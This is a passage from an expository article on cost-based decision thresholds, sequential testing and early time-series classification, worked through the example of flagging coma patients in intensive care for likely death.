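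Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give a general expression for this loss. When miscalibration leads to the wrong decision, the expected loss per case is

(*L* + *G*) × |true risk − threshold|.

Here *L* + *G* is 300 and the true risk is 0.04 below the threshold, so multiplying them gives the same 12 units. When the true and predicted risks are on the same side of the threshold, the decision is correct and there is no loss. At a ratio of 100 hours the threshold is 0.52, so flagging the same 100 patients would be correct, although the program would still overestimate the benefit.

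The patients most exposed to a wrong decision are therefore those whose risk is close to the threshold, as *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* also points out. Rothblum and Yona show that the same calibration error can do far more harm when the threshold is near 0 or 100 percent. At a threshold of 99 percent, one wrong flag cancels the benefit of 99 correct ones. If a program flags patients as certain to die and 3 percent of them survive, it loses, on average, the value of two correct flags for every patient it flags.

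Thresholds this high are also hard to check. At a ratio of 3,000 hours, a hospital would need about 186 flags in a row without an error to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1.6 percent of flags are wrong. Shekhar and colleagues had 218 test patients, of whom about 150 died if the death rate was the same as in their full data. A program that flagged all of those deaths and no survivors would still have produced too few flags to give that confidence.

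#### Correcting the risks or moving the threshold

Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, while boosted trees (models that add up many small decision trees) tend to be underconfident. One remedy for overconfidence is recalibration, which replaces each predicted risk with the death rate observed among past patients who received the same prediction. In the example, the program's 95 percent would become 80 percent, and the flags would stop. The other remedy is to keep the predictions and raise the threshold to the score at which the observed death rate reaches 84 percent. Both remedies need the same data, and they lead to the same decisions if the observed death rate never falls as the score rises.

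When the threshold moves, a program's probabilities have to be accurate over a wider range. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that with a fixed threshold, a program only has to put patients on the correct side of it, and its probabilities can otherwise be wrong. They recommend calibration across a range when nobody knows how common the outcome will be where the program is used. Calibration across a range is also needed when the threshold changes as the remaining time shrinks. With a ratio of 100 hours, the threshold rises from 0.52 or 0.68 to almost 1 over the last 48 hours, so the predicted risks have to be right throughout that range.

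Scores also have to mean the same thing at every hour. Many systems train a separate classifier for each length of recording, and a score of 0.9 at hour 10 may not correspond to the same death rate as 0.9 at hour 40. Renault and colleagues therefore calibrated every classifier in their comparison with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that turns scores into probabilities. They set aside part of the training data for this step.

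Even a perfectly calibrated model can miss some of the benefit. Suppose 100 patients all have a predicted risk of 80 percent, and 80 of them die, but half were certain to die and the other half had a 60 percent risk. With a threshold of 0.84, the program flags nobody. A program that could distinguish the two halves would flag the half certain to die and gain 50 × 48 = 2,400 units. Perez-Lebel and colleagues attribute such losses to grouping, which means that the model gives the same risk to patients whose true risks differ. Recalibration can't recover these losses because it gives everyone with the same score the same new risk.

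#### Allowing for errors in the risks

Because some miscalibration will remain, Rothblum and Yona choose the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the benefit lost compared with the best threshold in hindsight. If any predicted risk could be off by up to five percentage points, thresholds between 0.05 and 0.95 stay the same, but a threshold above 0.975 becomes 1, so the program never flags. This happens, for example, at a ratio of 3,000 hours with 48 hours left, where the threshold is 0.984.

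In a test on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, a version of the approach based on the average calibration error helped when the model had been trained on few patients. It also removed almost all the harm in a subgroup of patients who had been short of oxygen, for whom the model was poorly calibrated. But when there was plenty of training data and the assumed error was too large, being cautious lost much of the model's benefit.

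Even a respectable predictor can be far from these thresholds. In *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026) used data from the first day of intensive care to predict death in hospital for patients with strokes, head injuries and other severe neurological disorders. When they tested the model on 5,236 patients from other hospitals, the calibration slope was 0.84, where 1 is ideal and a lower value means that the predictions are too extreme. The model mildly overestimated risk in the tenth of patients with the highest predictions, the group for whom a decision to withdraw treatment would arise.

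Only 30 percent of the patients flagged at Cheng and colleagues' reported cut-off died. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that flagging beats never flagging only if the death rate among flagged patients is above the threshold. That 30 percent rate is below every positive threshold in the 48-hour table. At a ratio of 100 hours, each flag would lose about 22 units even if wrong flags also saved time. Cheng and colleagues chose the cut-off to describe the model's performance, not to guide treatment, and they say that doctors must not withdraw life support based on a high predicted risk alone. A higher cut-off would make the flags more reliable, but on the outside patients the model was useful only for thresholds up to about 0.51.

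### The remaining time is also a forecast

The formulas treat *R* as known, but nobody knows in advance how long a patient will stay, and the length of stay may depend on the outcome. *Outcomes of In-hospital Cardiac Arrest*, which covers 367 patients, reports a median intensive-care stay of 14 days for survivors and 1.8 days for those who died. *A study on the efficacy of APACHE-IV for predicting mortality* found the opposite pattern among 839 patients in an Iranian intensive care unit, with a mean stay of 14.3 days for those who died and 10.2 days for survivors.

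If only correct flags save time, the threshold depends only on the time left for patients who would die. If wrong flags save time too, both groups matter. Writing *R*_d for the expected time left if the patient would die and *R*_w if the patient would wake up, and assuming that *R*_w is shorter than the cost ratio, the first threshold becomes

(*M*/*s* − *R*_w)/(*M*/*s* − *R*_w + *R*_d).

Suppose a hospital used the stays in the cardiac arrest study as first-day forecasts, even though they are whole stays rather than the time left at a decision. A correct flag would save 43 hours and a wrong one 336. At a cost ratio of 300 hours, a wrong flag would still score 336 − 300 = 36 units, so the rule would again flag everyone. Most of the supposed savings would come from giving up on patients who were going to recover. If the rule counted only the time saved by correct flags, the threshold would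 be 0.87.

Stays also vary widely among patients with the same outcome. *Creatine Kinase as a Prognostic Factor for Mortality in Extracorporeal Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* followed 102 patients who were connected during resuscitation to a machine that circulated and oxygenated their blood. Among those who died, the middle half stayed between 1.1 and 10.9 days. At a ratio of 300 hours, if only correct flags save time, the threshold would be 0.92 for a 1.1-day stay and 0.53 for a 10.9-day stay. If the program can't distinguish these patients, it should use the mean time left, because savings are proportional to time. The median, which hospital studies often report, would usually be too low because a few very long stays raise the mean.

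## When waiting is worth more than acting now

A positive expected benefit means that flagging a patient now is better than never flagging, but the program can also wait and decide later. Suppose the coma patient has 48 hours left, a 60 percent risk of death and a cost ratio of 100 hours, and that wrong flags also save time. Flagging now is worth 48 − 0.4 × 100 = 8 units. Now suppose a test in 12 hours will settle whether the patient would wake up. If the result is bad, the program flags the patient and saves the remaining 36 hours. If it is good, the program doesn't flag and the benefit is zero. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 36 = 21.6 units, more than twice as much as flagging now.

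Benefitter flags at the first hour when its estimated benefit is above zero, so with a correct estimate it would flag this patient at once. The wait costs 12 units if the patient is going to die, which is 7.2 on average. It avoids a loss of 52 units if the patient would have woken up, which is 20.8 on average. In general, waiting *d* hours for a decisive test pays if

*d* < (*M*/*s* − *R*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

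For this patient the limit is about 35 hours. It falls to 13 hours at an 80 percent risk of death and to less than three hours at 95 percent, because the test has less doubt to remove. These figures are upper limits because no real test is decisive, and a less reliable test that gives results at the same hour is worth a shorter wait.

The continuation value is the expected benefit of waiting and then deciding as well as possible. The correct rule is to flag a patient as soon as the benefit of flagging now is at least the continuation value. The continuation value is never below zero, because the hospital can always leave the patient unflagged. The rule therefore never flags a patient whose risk is below the threshold at which flagging now is as good as never flagging, but it often waits even when the risk is above that threshold.

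### Working backwards from the last chance to flag

The continuation value depends on later decisions, which in turn depend on the decisions after them. Backward induction therefore starts at the deadline, when waiting is no longer possible, and works back one step at a time.

Suppose doctors will read the patient's EEG in 12 hours and again in 24, and the second reading is the last chance to flag. A patient who is going to die has an 80 percent chance of a bad reading each time, and a patient who would wake up has a 20 percent chance. The patient's 60 percent risk of death is the same as odds of 1.5 to 1. A bad reading multiplies those odds by four, and a good one divides them by four.

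| Readings so far | Hours left | Risk of death | Flag now | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bad | 24 | 96% | 20 | 0 | Flag |
| One bad, one good | 24 | 60% | −16 | 0 | Don't flag |
| Two good | 24 | 9% | −67.4 | 0 | Don't flag |
| One bad | 36 | 86% | 21.7 | 14.3 | Flag |
| One good | 36 | 27% | −36.7 | 0 | Don't flag |
| None | 48 | 60% | 8 | 12.2 | Wait |

The calculation starts with the top three rows. With 24 hours left, a flag is justified only after two bad readings, and it is then worth 20 units.

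The next two rows cover the decision with 36 hours left. After one bad reading, the chance that the second will also be bad is 71 percent, so waiting is worth 0.71 × 20 = 14.3 units. A flag now is worth 21.7, so the program should flag now. After one good reading, neither result of the second reading would justify a flag, so the continuation value is zero.

The last step is the decision with 48 hours left. The first reading has a 56 percent chance of being bad, in which case flagging would be worth 21.7 units. Waiting is therefore worth 12.2 units, compared with 8 for flagging at once. The best plan is to wait for the first reading and flag the patient only if it is bad.

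The best plan depends on the cost ratio. At 300 hours, flagging after one bad reading would lose 6.9 units, while waiting for the second reading is worth 8.6, so the program should flag only after two bad readings. At 3,000 hours, even two bad readings leave too much doubt, so the program should never flag.

Yu (2026), in *CC-AOS*, writes the same recursion in terms of costs. The lowest expected cost at any step is either the cost of deciding now or the cost of one more observation plus the lowest expected cost after it, whichever is smaller. The benefit version needs no separate term for the cost of waiting, because the shorter remaining time already accounts for it.

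### Wald's test and its two boundaries

In the 1940s, statisticians solved a simpler version of the problem, with two hypotheses, independent observations and no deadline. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) illustrates it with a coin that favours either heads or tails by a known amount. Suppose the chance of heads is either 60 or 40 percent. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the tosses so far are if the chance is 60 percent than if it is 40 percent. Each head multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each tail divides it by 1.5, so it depends only on the lead of heads over tails. A lead of ten gives a ratio of about 58, however many tosses it took.

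In the sequential probability ratio test, from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), the observer keeps collecting data while the likelihood ratio stays between two fixed boundaries. The observer accepts the first hypothesis if the ratio crosses the upper boundary and the second if it crosses the lower. For the coin, with equal penalties for the two errors, this means tossing until heads or tails leads by a set number.

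The boundaries depend on the error rates the user will accept. The upper boundary is roughly (1 − β)/α and the lower one β/(1 − α), where α is the false positive rate and β the false negative rate. If a hospital accepts wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of survivors and missing 20 percent of deaths, the program flags a patient once the data are about 800 times as probable for someone who will die as for someone who will survive. It predicts survival once the data are about five times as probable for someone who will survive as for someone who will die.

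Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates at least as low as this test's needs fewer observations on average. The result holds under both hypotheses, so even if such a test takes longer for patients who survive, it can't be faster on average for patients who die.

Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated how much time a sequential test saves compared with a test of fixed length when a noisy signal drifts either up or down. With equal limits on the two error rates, the average saving is between 36 and 75 percent, and at an error rate of 5 percent it is 51 percent. Stricter limits increase the percentage saved, but only slowly. A saving of 70 percent requires an error rate of about one in five million.

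When the two error limits are unequal, the saving depends on which hypothesis is true. For the hospital that accepts error rates of 0.1 and 20 percent, their formulas give an average saving of 79 percent for patients who would wake up, but only 35 percent for those who will die. Only flags free intensive-care time, so the larger saving is for patients whose early answer has no value in the hospital's calculation.

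### A tenfold higher ratio and a slightly longer wait

Wald's test is built from tolerated error rates, but a hospital with a cost ratio has costs to work from instead. In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) assigned a cost to each observation and a loss to each wrong action. They gave an explicit solution for two actions when the observations are independent and their total cost is proportional to their number. The costs, the losses and the prior probabilities of the two hypotheses determine the test's boundaries, which in turn determine the error rates.

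The information per observation, *D*, is the average amount by which one observation moves the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio towards the true hypothesis. A head moves the logarithm by 0.405 and a tail moves it back by the same amount. If heads come up 60 percent of the time, the average movement is (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.405, or about 0.08 per toss.

When the cost per observation is small, the best boundaries on the likelihood ratio are proportional to the loss per error divided by that cost, according to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024). If the ratio of loss to cost becomes ten times as large, the boundary moves ten times further out, which is ln 10, or about 2.3, on the logarithmic scale. Each observation moves the log-likelihood ratio an average distance of *D*, so the test needs about 2.3/*D* more observations, which is 28 tosses for the coin.

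The formulas that Pabbaraju and colleagues use for the coin make it possible to check the approximation. If the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start and each toss costs one unit, the best rules are:

| Loss per error, in tosses | Lead needed to stop | Average number of tosses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 13 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 54 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 16 | 80 | 0.15% |
| 100,000 | 22 | 110 | 0.013% |

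The last two increases add 26 and 30 tosses, close to the predicted 28. The steps are uneven because the lead has to be a whole number. The first increase adds about 40 because, at a ratio of 100, the penalty for each toss is not small compared with the value of the information it provides, so the best rule stops early and allows many errors.

If one toss stands for one hour of monitoring, the ratio of loss to cost is the cost ratio *M*/*s*. Whether an error is judged as bad as 1,000 or 10,000 hours of monitoring would change the average wait by about a day. Better measurements could have a larger effect, because doubling *D* roughly halves the wait at any high ratio. But the coma patient has only 48 hours left, and at a ratio of 1,000 the best rule without a deadline takes 54 hours on average. Although the wait grows only logarithmically with the ratio, the rule is practical at high ratios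 only if there is time to collect the evidence.

A better test could improve on this relationship only slightly. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) compares the average length of Wald's test with the minimum that information theory allows. In its calculations, the test's average length was at most 0.8 percent above the minimum for the error rates it actually achieved, but up to 14 percent above the minimum for the error rates it was set to achieve. The larger gap arises mainly because the last observation often carries the likelihood ratio past the boundary, so the test ends with more evidence than the user required.

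### What a deadline does to the boundaries

Without a deadline, the stopping boundaries stay constant. Skibinsky (1963) explains why in *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. The gain from continuing depends on past observations only through the likelihood ratio. A lead of three after five tosses offers the same prospects as a lead of three after 51, and the cost of the earlier tosses can't be recovered in either case, so the decision should be the same. Continuing is worthwhile only in a middle range of probabilities, because near certainty another observation adds to the cost but is unlikely to change the decision.

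With a deadline, the two people are no longer in the same position, because one may have fewer tosses left. Suppose an error costs 100 units, a toss costs one, and the tosses will run out. Backward induction gives this rule:

| Tosses left | Lead needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 4 |
| 3 to 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

The boundaries narrow because waiting becomes less valuable as the chances to use new evidence run out. When no tosses are left, the only option is to guess the side that leads. A narrowing boundary also makes late decisions less reliable than early ones. The guess is wrong 16 percent of the time with a lead of four and 40 percent of the time with a lead of one.

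The coin example also shows that a program that compares stopping with only one more observation can stop too early. With a lead of one and two tosses left, the expected cost is 40 units for stopping, 41 for taking exactly one more toss, and 37.2 for taking both. One toss alone doesn't help because it can produce a tie but can't put the other side ahead.

Dachraoui and colleagues avoid this mistake with a method that estimates the expected cost of deciding at each future step, and decides now only if no later step has a lower expected cost. Forecasting these costs also gives people time to prepare for a breakdown or an organ failure. But the method compares fixed future times, and a plan that adapts to new results can have a lower expected cost. In the coin example, the best plan takes the first toss and skips the second if the lead has grown to two, which lowers the expected cost to 36.7.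 If the probabilities are correct, comparing fixed times can therefore undervalue waiting but never overvalue it.

A deadline by itself doesn't encourage an early decision. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) considers tests where the reward for rejecting a hypothesis is the same at any time before a hard deadline. It finds that, for the mean of normally distributed data, the best such test always waits for all the data, because rejecting early would give up evidence without increasing the reward. A program has a reason to act sooner only if there is a penalty for delay or the savings shrink with time.

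Boundaries can also move without a deadline if the strength of the signal is unknown. *Bayesian sequential composite hypothesis testing in discrete time* (2021) explains that each hypothesis then covers a range of possible values, and the same probability can mean different things at different times. An 80 percent probability based on five observations can still change much more than one based on 500. In many such models, the boundaries move steadily in one direction.

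### Why the coma patient has only one boundary

Wald's test has a lower boundary because each observation has a cost, and accepting either hypothesis ends the observations. In the coma example, predicting survival changes nothing and the calculation assigns no cost to monitoring, so there is no reason to predict survival early. Even when a patient seems almost certain to wake up, the program should keep observing, since later evidence could still justify a flag. The program therefore needs only the upper boundary, where it flags the patient.

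As the remaining hours decrease, a flag becomes less valuable, which raises the threshold for flagging, but there are also fewer chances to learn by waiting, which lowers it. The table gives the risk of death above which flagging is best at a cost ratio of 100 hours. The last two columns assume that a decisive test result will arrive in 12 hours.

| Hours left | No test, wrong flags also save time | No test, only correct flags save time | Test, wrong flags also save time | Test, only correct flags save time |
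|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The prospect of a test makes the most difference early, when the threshold for flagging now rather than never is at its lowest. If only correct flags save time, the threshold with a test is

(*M*/*s*)/(*M*/*s* + *d*),

which is the earlier formula with the delay *d* in place of the remaining time *R*. A flag now gains only the hours until the test, because a patient who is going to die would receive a flag after the test anyway. The threshold therefore stays at 0.89 while at least 12 hours remain, even though there is a deadline.

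Waiting doesn't correct unreasonable error costs. At a cost ratio of 40 hours with 48 hours left, the rule that credits wrong flags with saved time would still flag everyone immediately, because a decisive test could only prevent flags that the rule counts as a net gain.

A lower boundary can still be useful when there is a default action. If each hour of monitoring used up resources, such as a technician's time, it would make sense to stop monitoring patients who were very likely to wake up. The same is true of a maintenance sensor with a limited battery. The program would still raise no flag, but stopping early would save the technician's time or the sensor's battery.

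### When the bad state begins at an unknown time

So far, the patient's outcome has been one of two possibilities, fixed from the start. But an infection or a machine fault may begin during monitoring, and statisticians call the task of noticing it quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes Albert Shiryaev's solution for the case where observations are independent and the change has a constant chance of beginning at each step.

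The program tracks the probability that the change has already happened. At each step it first raises this probability slightly, because the change may have begun since the last observation, and then updates it with the likelihood ratio of the new observation. It sounds an alarm when the probability passes a fixed threshold, chosen to minimise the average delay after the change plus a penalty multiplied by the probability of a false alarm. Delay is counted in time steps, so the penalty is the number of steps of delay that are as bad as one false alarm.

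This method also has only one threshold, because waiting carries no penalty until the change has happened. The threshold is constant because the chance of a change stays the same over time and monitoring has no fixed end. The method counts an alarm one hour before the change as false, even though a doctor might find an hour's warning useful. It therefore suits detection better than prediction.

The logarithmic effect also reappears. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a signal whose average shifts by one standard deviation, which gives a *D* of 0.5. Reducing the false alarm probability from 0.56 to 0.056 percent increased the average delay from 13.9 to 18.6 observations. Reducing it by another factor of 100 added nine more observations, or about 4.5 for each factor of ten. In another of their examples, the shift was only a tenth of a standard deviation, which makes *D* 100 times smaller. The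 alarm came about 500 observations after the change, even with a threshold of only 80 percent.

Often nobody can put a probability on when the change will begin, so researchers limit the false alarm rate, measured over a long period without any change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes the same trade-off in that setting, where a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

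### Where real monitoring data break the assumptions

Successive measurements from a patient are not independent, and *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* names this as a difference between early classification and Wald's setting. Suppose the second EEG reading in the earlier example always repeats the first, because the same lingering sedative affects both. After two bad readings, a program that treats them as independent raises its estimate of the risk of death to 96 percent, although the actual risk is still 86 percent. At a cost ratio of 300 hours, the program calculates that a flag will gain 12 units, but the flag actually loses 19 on average. More frequent readings would make the error worse, since the program would count the same evidence many times.

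Wald's test can allow for dependence between measurements if the program uses the probability of each measurement given all the earlier ones. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a 1981 result by Tze Leung Lai, which shows that the test then comes close to the best possible as the permitted error rates approach zero, provided the average evidence per observation converges quickly enough. *Toward Asymptotic Optimality* (2023) relies on this kind of guarantee in choosing Wald's test as the stopping rule for early classification. But very low error rates usually require long recordings, so the guarantee is of little use for a patient with 48 hours left.

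The theory also assumes the probabilities are known. Dachraoui and colleagues consider estimating them to be the main difficulty in using Wald's test. For a coma patient, the program would have to use data from a few hundred earlier patients to estimate the probability of an entire multichannel EEG recording under each outcome.

The rate at which information arrives also varies. Sedatives can obscure the brain's activity for the first day or more, so an hour of recording on the third day may be far more informative than an hour on the first. Waiting early on is therefore more valuable than a constant *D* would suggest, and a program that looked only an hour or two ahead would miss this extra value. The deadline is also uncertain. A patient may die or leave intensive care before the next test, in which case the program can no longer save any time by flagging after that test.

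Backward induction requires a summary of the past that contains everything relevant to the future, and the probabilities of what comes next. It doesn't require independent observations, a constant rate of information or a fixed deadline. For the coin, the lead and the number of tosses left are enough of a summary. For an EEG, nobody knows a complete summary, and Yu treats a learned one as an approximation. The continuation value then has to be estimated from past recordings, and that estimate has errors of its own.

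## Learning the rule from data, and relearning it when costs change

Most methods that use old recordings to learn when to stop have two separate parts, a classifier that estimates the probability of each outcome from the data so far and a trigger that decides whether to act on that estimate or wait. Benefitter is an exception because it learns both together. Keeping the two apart lets researchers compare triggers fairly, because every trigger can use the same classifier.

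### Four ways to trigger a decision

Suppose a recording lasts 72 hours, each hour of waiting costs one unit, and either kind of error costs 100. As in most of this literature, predicting survival ends the wait, just as raising a flag does.

The simplest trigger is a confidence threshold: the program decides as soon as the probability of the likelier outcome passes a fixed level. To choose the level, a developer replays the training recordings with each candidate and keeps the one with the lowest average cost. Suppose each hour of waiting costs 1 unit and an error costs 100. With a threshold of 0.8, the program decides at hour 20 on average and is wrong 15 percent of the time, for an average cost of 20 + 15 = 35 units. With a threshold of 0.9, it decides at hour 30 and is wrong 8 percent of the time, for a cost of 38, so 0.8 is better. If an error cost 300 units, the totals would be 65 and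 54, and 0.9 would be better. Because the costs are used only in tuning, somebody has to tune the threshold again if they change.

The Stopping Rule, which Mori and colleagues published in 2017, adds the time to the decision. The program decides when

γ₁*p*₁ + γ₂*p*₂ + γ₃(*t*/*T*) > 0,

where *p*₁ is the highest class probability, *p*₂ is its lead over the runner-up, and *t*/*T* is the share of the recording seen so far. Training tries about a thousand combinations of the three weights and keeps the cheapest. With only two outcomes, *p*₂ equals 2*p*₁ − 1, so the rule is a confidence threshold that rises or falls in a straight line over time. The coma patient's threshold is such a line if wrong flags also save time. For a 72-hour recording, weights of 0.44, 0.28 and −0.72 reproduce it, with 0.52 at 48 hours left and 0.88 at 12. Training could also produce a falling threshold, which would suit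 the coin-tossing problem, where the lead needed to stop shrinks towards the deadline.

Economy builds on the method of Dachraoui and colleagues, which decides now only if no later time looks cheaper. The version in *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* that sorts recordings by confidence works in four steps:

1. At each time step, training sorts the old recordings into equally large groups by the classifier's output.
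2. It counts how often recordings move from one group to another between time steps, and how often the classifier is wrong in each group.
3. For a new patient, the program finds the current group and works out the chance of being in each group at every later step.
4. It multiplies the error rates by the error costs, adds the cost of the delay, and compares the totals.

Suppose each hour of waiting costs 1 unit, an error costs 100, and the classifier gives a patient an 80 percent risk of death at hour 24. Deciding now has an expected cost of 24 + 20 = 44 units. By hour 36, similar patients have a 75 percent chance of being in a group where 5 percent of predictions are wrong and a 25 percent chance of being in one where 35 percent are wrong. The expected error rate is then 12.5 percent, so deciding at hour 36 would cost 48.5 units, and the program should decide now. If an error cost 300 units,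 the totals would be 84 and 73.5, and the program should wait. The groups and error rates are the same in both cases, so a hospital that revises its costs can enter the new figures without retraining.

Calimera, by Bilski and Jastrzebska (2023), estimates the difference between the cost of deciding now and the lowest cost still to come. Training works backwards from the end of each recording. In this example an error costs 300 units and the program can decide at three times:

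| Hour | Classifier's confidence | Cost of deciding then | Best later cost | Later cost minus present cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 63 | none left | 0 |
| 36 | 82% | 90 | 63 | −27 |
| 24 | 80% | 84 | 63 | −21 |

A negative difference means that waiting has the lower cost. A program that looked only one step ahead from hour 24 would compare 84 with 90 and decide too soon. Calimera fits a regression for each time step that predicts the difference from the classifier's output. It uses predictions from the regressions already fitted for later steps instead of the lowest later cost in the table, because nobody at the bedside can know in advance which hour will have the lowest cost. Benefitter also predicts a value at each hour, but it compares a flag now with no flag at all, rather than with a later decision.

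### How the triggers performed on the same data

Renault and colleagues gave every trigger the same set of 20 classifiers, one for each additional 5 percent of the series. They used 77 standard datasets and a new collection of 34 that nobody had rescaled. To vary the costs, they gave errors a weight α and delay a weight 1 − α, in steps of 0.1, and counted waiting for the whole series as a delay of 1. An error is then as bad as waiting through α/(1 − α) whole series, which gives these cost ratios:

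| Weight on errors (α) | Cost ratio, in series lengths | Cost ratio for a 72-hour recording |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 31 hours |
| 0.5 | 1 | 72 hours |
| 0.8 | 4 | 288 hours |
| 0.9 | 9 | 648 hours |
| 1.0 | delay costs nothing | no limit |

The grid has no setting between one where a wrong flag is as bad as 648 lost hours and one where delay carries no penalty, so it would not cover a hospital that considers a wrong flag as bad as 3,000 lost hours.

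When all errors carried equal penalties and the cost of delay rose steadily, four triggers did best on the standard datasets at almost every weight: the Stopping Rule, Economy, Calimera and the plain confidence threshold. Their lead over the rest was statistically significant at a weight of 0.5. Nobody had published the plain threshold as a separate method because it seemed too obvious, but it performed about as well as methods that forecast future costs.

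Two even simpler rules, always deciding at the first opportunity and always waiting for the whole series, also did well. Between them, they beat most of the methods at seven of ten weights. At a weight of 0.3, guessing between two equally likely classes is as bad, on average, as a delay of 0.21 of the series length, so even perfect information isn't worth waiting for beyond about the first fifth of the series. When delay carries almost no penalty, waiting to the end is nearly always right. The two rules have about the same cost at a weight of 0.8, where a learned trigger can help most. Results at that weight are therefore more informative than an average over all the weights.

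Several established methods did worse than the naive rules because they ignore the costs. The nearest-neighbour method developed from Xing and colleagues' work used about half of each series and was right 64 percent of the time, whatever the weight. ECDIRE also used about half and was right 77 percent of the time. These could be reasonable compromises at one cost ratio, but a user with a different ratio gets the same decisions.

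The ranking changed when a missed anomaly cost 100 times as much as a false alarm. Economy did best on the 34 new datasets, where Renault and colleagues had made anomalies 20 percent of the cases, and the plain threshold dropped out of the leading group. The Stopping Rule equalled or overtook Economy when delay carried little weight. Calimera fell behind when delay mattered most, which Renault and colleagues attribute to its estimating costs from the predicted class alone. But on the 77 standard datasets, under the same costs, Calimera beat every other method at every delay weight. The evidence favouring Economy under these costs therefore comes from only one of the two collections, and a developer would do well to test both methods on their own data.

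When Renault and colleagues left out calibration, the costs of both Calimera and the plain threshold rose significantly at a weight of 0.8. Calimera computes its training targets from the classifier's probabilities, so wrong probabilities give wrong targets. The plain threshold uses the same cutoff at every time step, but without calibration the scores aren't comparable between steps. Replacing the classifier with either of two others hardly changed the ranking of the triggers. The benchmark left out methods that learn the classifier and the trigger together, including Benefitter, so it doesn't compare Benefitter with Economy.

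### Whether the gains would survive in a live stream

In these datasets, every series has a known start and belongs to one of the listed classes. Wu and colleagues argue that live data rarely come in this form. In their analogy with spoken words, a program that has learned to recognise "cat" and "dog" from their first sounds will also respond to "catalog" and "dogmatic". A pattern can also appear inside a longer one, as "light" does in "lightweight", or match a harmless one, as "flower" sounds like "flour". Retracting the prediction after hearing the rest of the word doesn't help, because the purpose of predicting early is to act before then.

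To test this on measurements, they took recordings from a benchmark of hand movements, in which actors either draw a gun or point a finger, and placed them between long stretches of random data. A recent early classifier produced thousands of false alarms for every correct one.

They also give the example of a distillation column, where cleaning up after foam builds up costs $1,000 and an engineer who gets a warning can prevent the foam for $200. At least one alarm in five must be correct for a warning system to break even, because the $800 saved by a correct warning covers the response to four false ones. They put the limit at five false alarms for each correct one, which leaves out the $200 spent responding to the correct warning. A system with a thousand false alarms for each correct one would lose about $199,000 for every $1,000 cleaning it prevented.

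Achenchabe and colleagues answer that a trigger learns from ambiguous beginnings. If "cat" often turns into "cattle" in the training data, the expected cost of deciding after the first syllable is high, so the program waits. This is true of Economy and Calimera, but only for ambiguities in the training data. A program trained on two gestures has no examples of somebody taking off their glasses or looking at a watch, so it can't learn to wait in case a movement turns out to be one of those.

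Achenchabe and colleagues answer another of the complaints more convincingly. Wu and colleagues mock a study that classified heartbeats from 64 percent of the signal, because a beat lasts half a second and the doctor would gain only 0.18 seconds. Achenchabe and colleagues reply that the delay cost in such a case is close to zero, so a trigger that takes costs into account would wait.

The objection applies less to the coma patient. Monitoring starts after a cardiac arrest, every patient has one of two outcomes, and the training data come from the same kind of patient, so the program doesn't have to pick out its cases from a stream of unrelated events. A glucose sensor worn for two weeks is closer to the situation Wu and colleagues describe, since very few of its readings precede any event.

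#### Information from the future

The other part of the objection is that each series is rescaled by its overall mean and spread, which a live program can't compute until the series ends. Wu and colleagues shifted each test recording of the hand movements up or down by a small random amount, equivalent to tilting the camera by about two degrees. The accuracy of six early classifiers fell from 87–95 percent to 59–71 percent.

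Wu and colleagues found a second flaw in the same data, which Keogh had helped to record in 2003. A metronome gave the actors five seconds for each movement, and most of them spent the last one or two seconds standing with a hand at their side. A program that decides after 60 percent of such a recording has only skipped this idle padding, not predicted the movement early. They suspect that padding explains much of the apparent success in other datasets.

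Achenchabe and colleagues accepted the point about rescaling and recommended dropping the affected datasets. Renault and colleagues then assembled their collection of 34 datasets, taking 14 from the standard archive and making 20 from regression problems by splitting a numerical target into two classes. They also required that classification improve as more of the series arrives, which excludes problems where there is no reason to wait. But in the test portion of one dataset, on sentiment about Bitcoin, the classifiers did worse in the middle and at the end of the series than near the start.

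To measure the leak, they rescaled a copy of the new collection and trained every trigger on both versions. At a weight of 0.8, only one trigger had a lower average cost on the rescaled data, and two did significantly worse, so rescaling hadn't made the methods look better on these datasets. The tilted-camera experiment tested something different. In that experiment, Wu and colleagues trained on rescaled data and tested on shifted data, as would happen if somebody connected a benchmark model to a sensor, whereas Renault and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of data each time. The new collection also doesn't address the false alarms in a stream, because its series still have a fixed start and end.

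Future data can leak in through other processing steps besides rescaling. In *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends*, Hossain and Gani (2026) predict whether meltwater lakes on the Greenland ice sheet will drain quickly, drain slowly, freeze over or disappear under snow. The usual processing of the satellite data fills gaps from the readings on both sides, smooths over days before and after, and attaches whole-season averages to every day. Hossain and Gani replaced all of these steps with versions that use only past days, and lost at most 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. The coma researchers' straight-line gap filling also relies on later readings.

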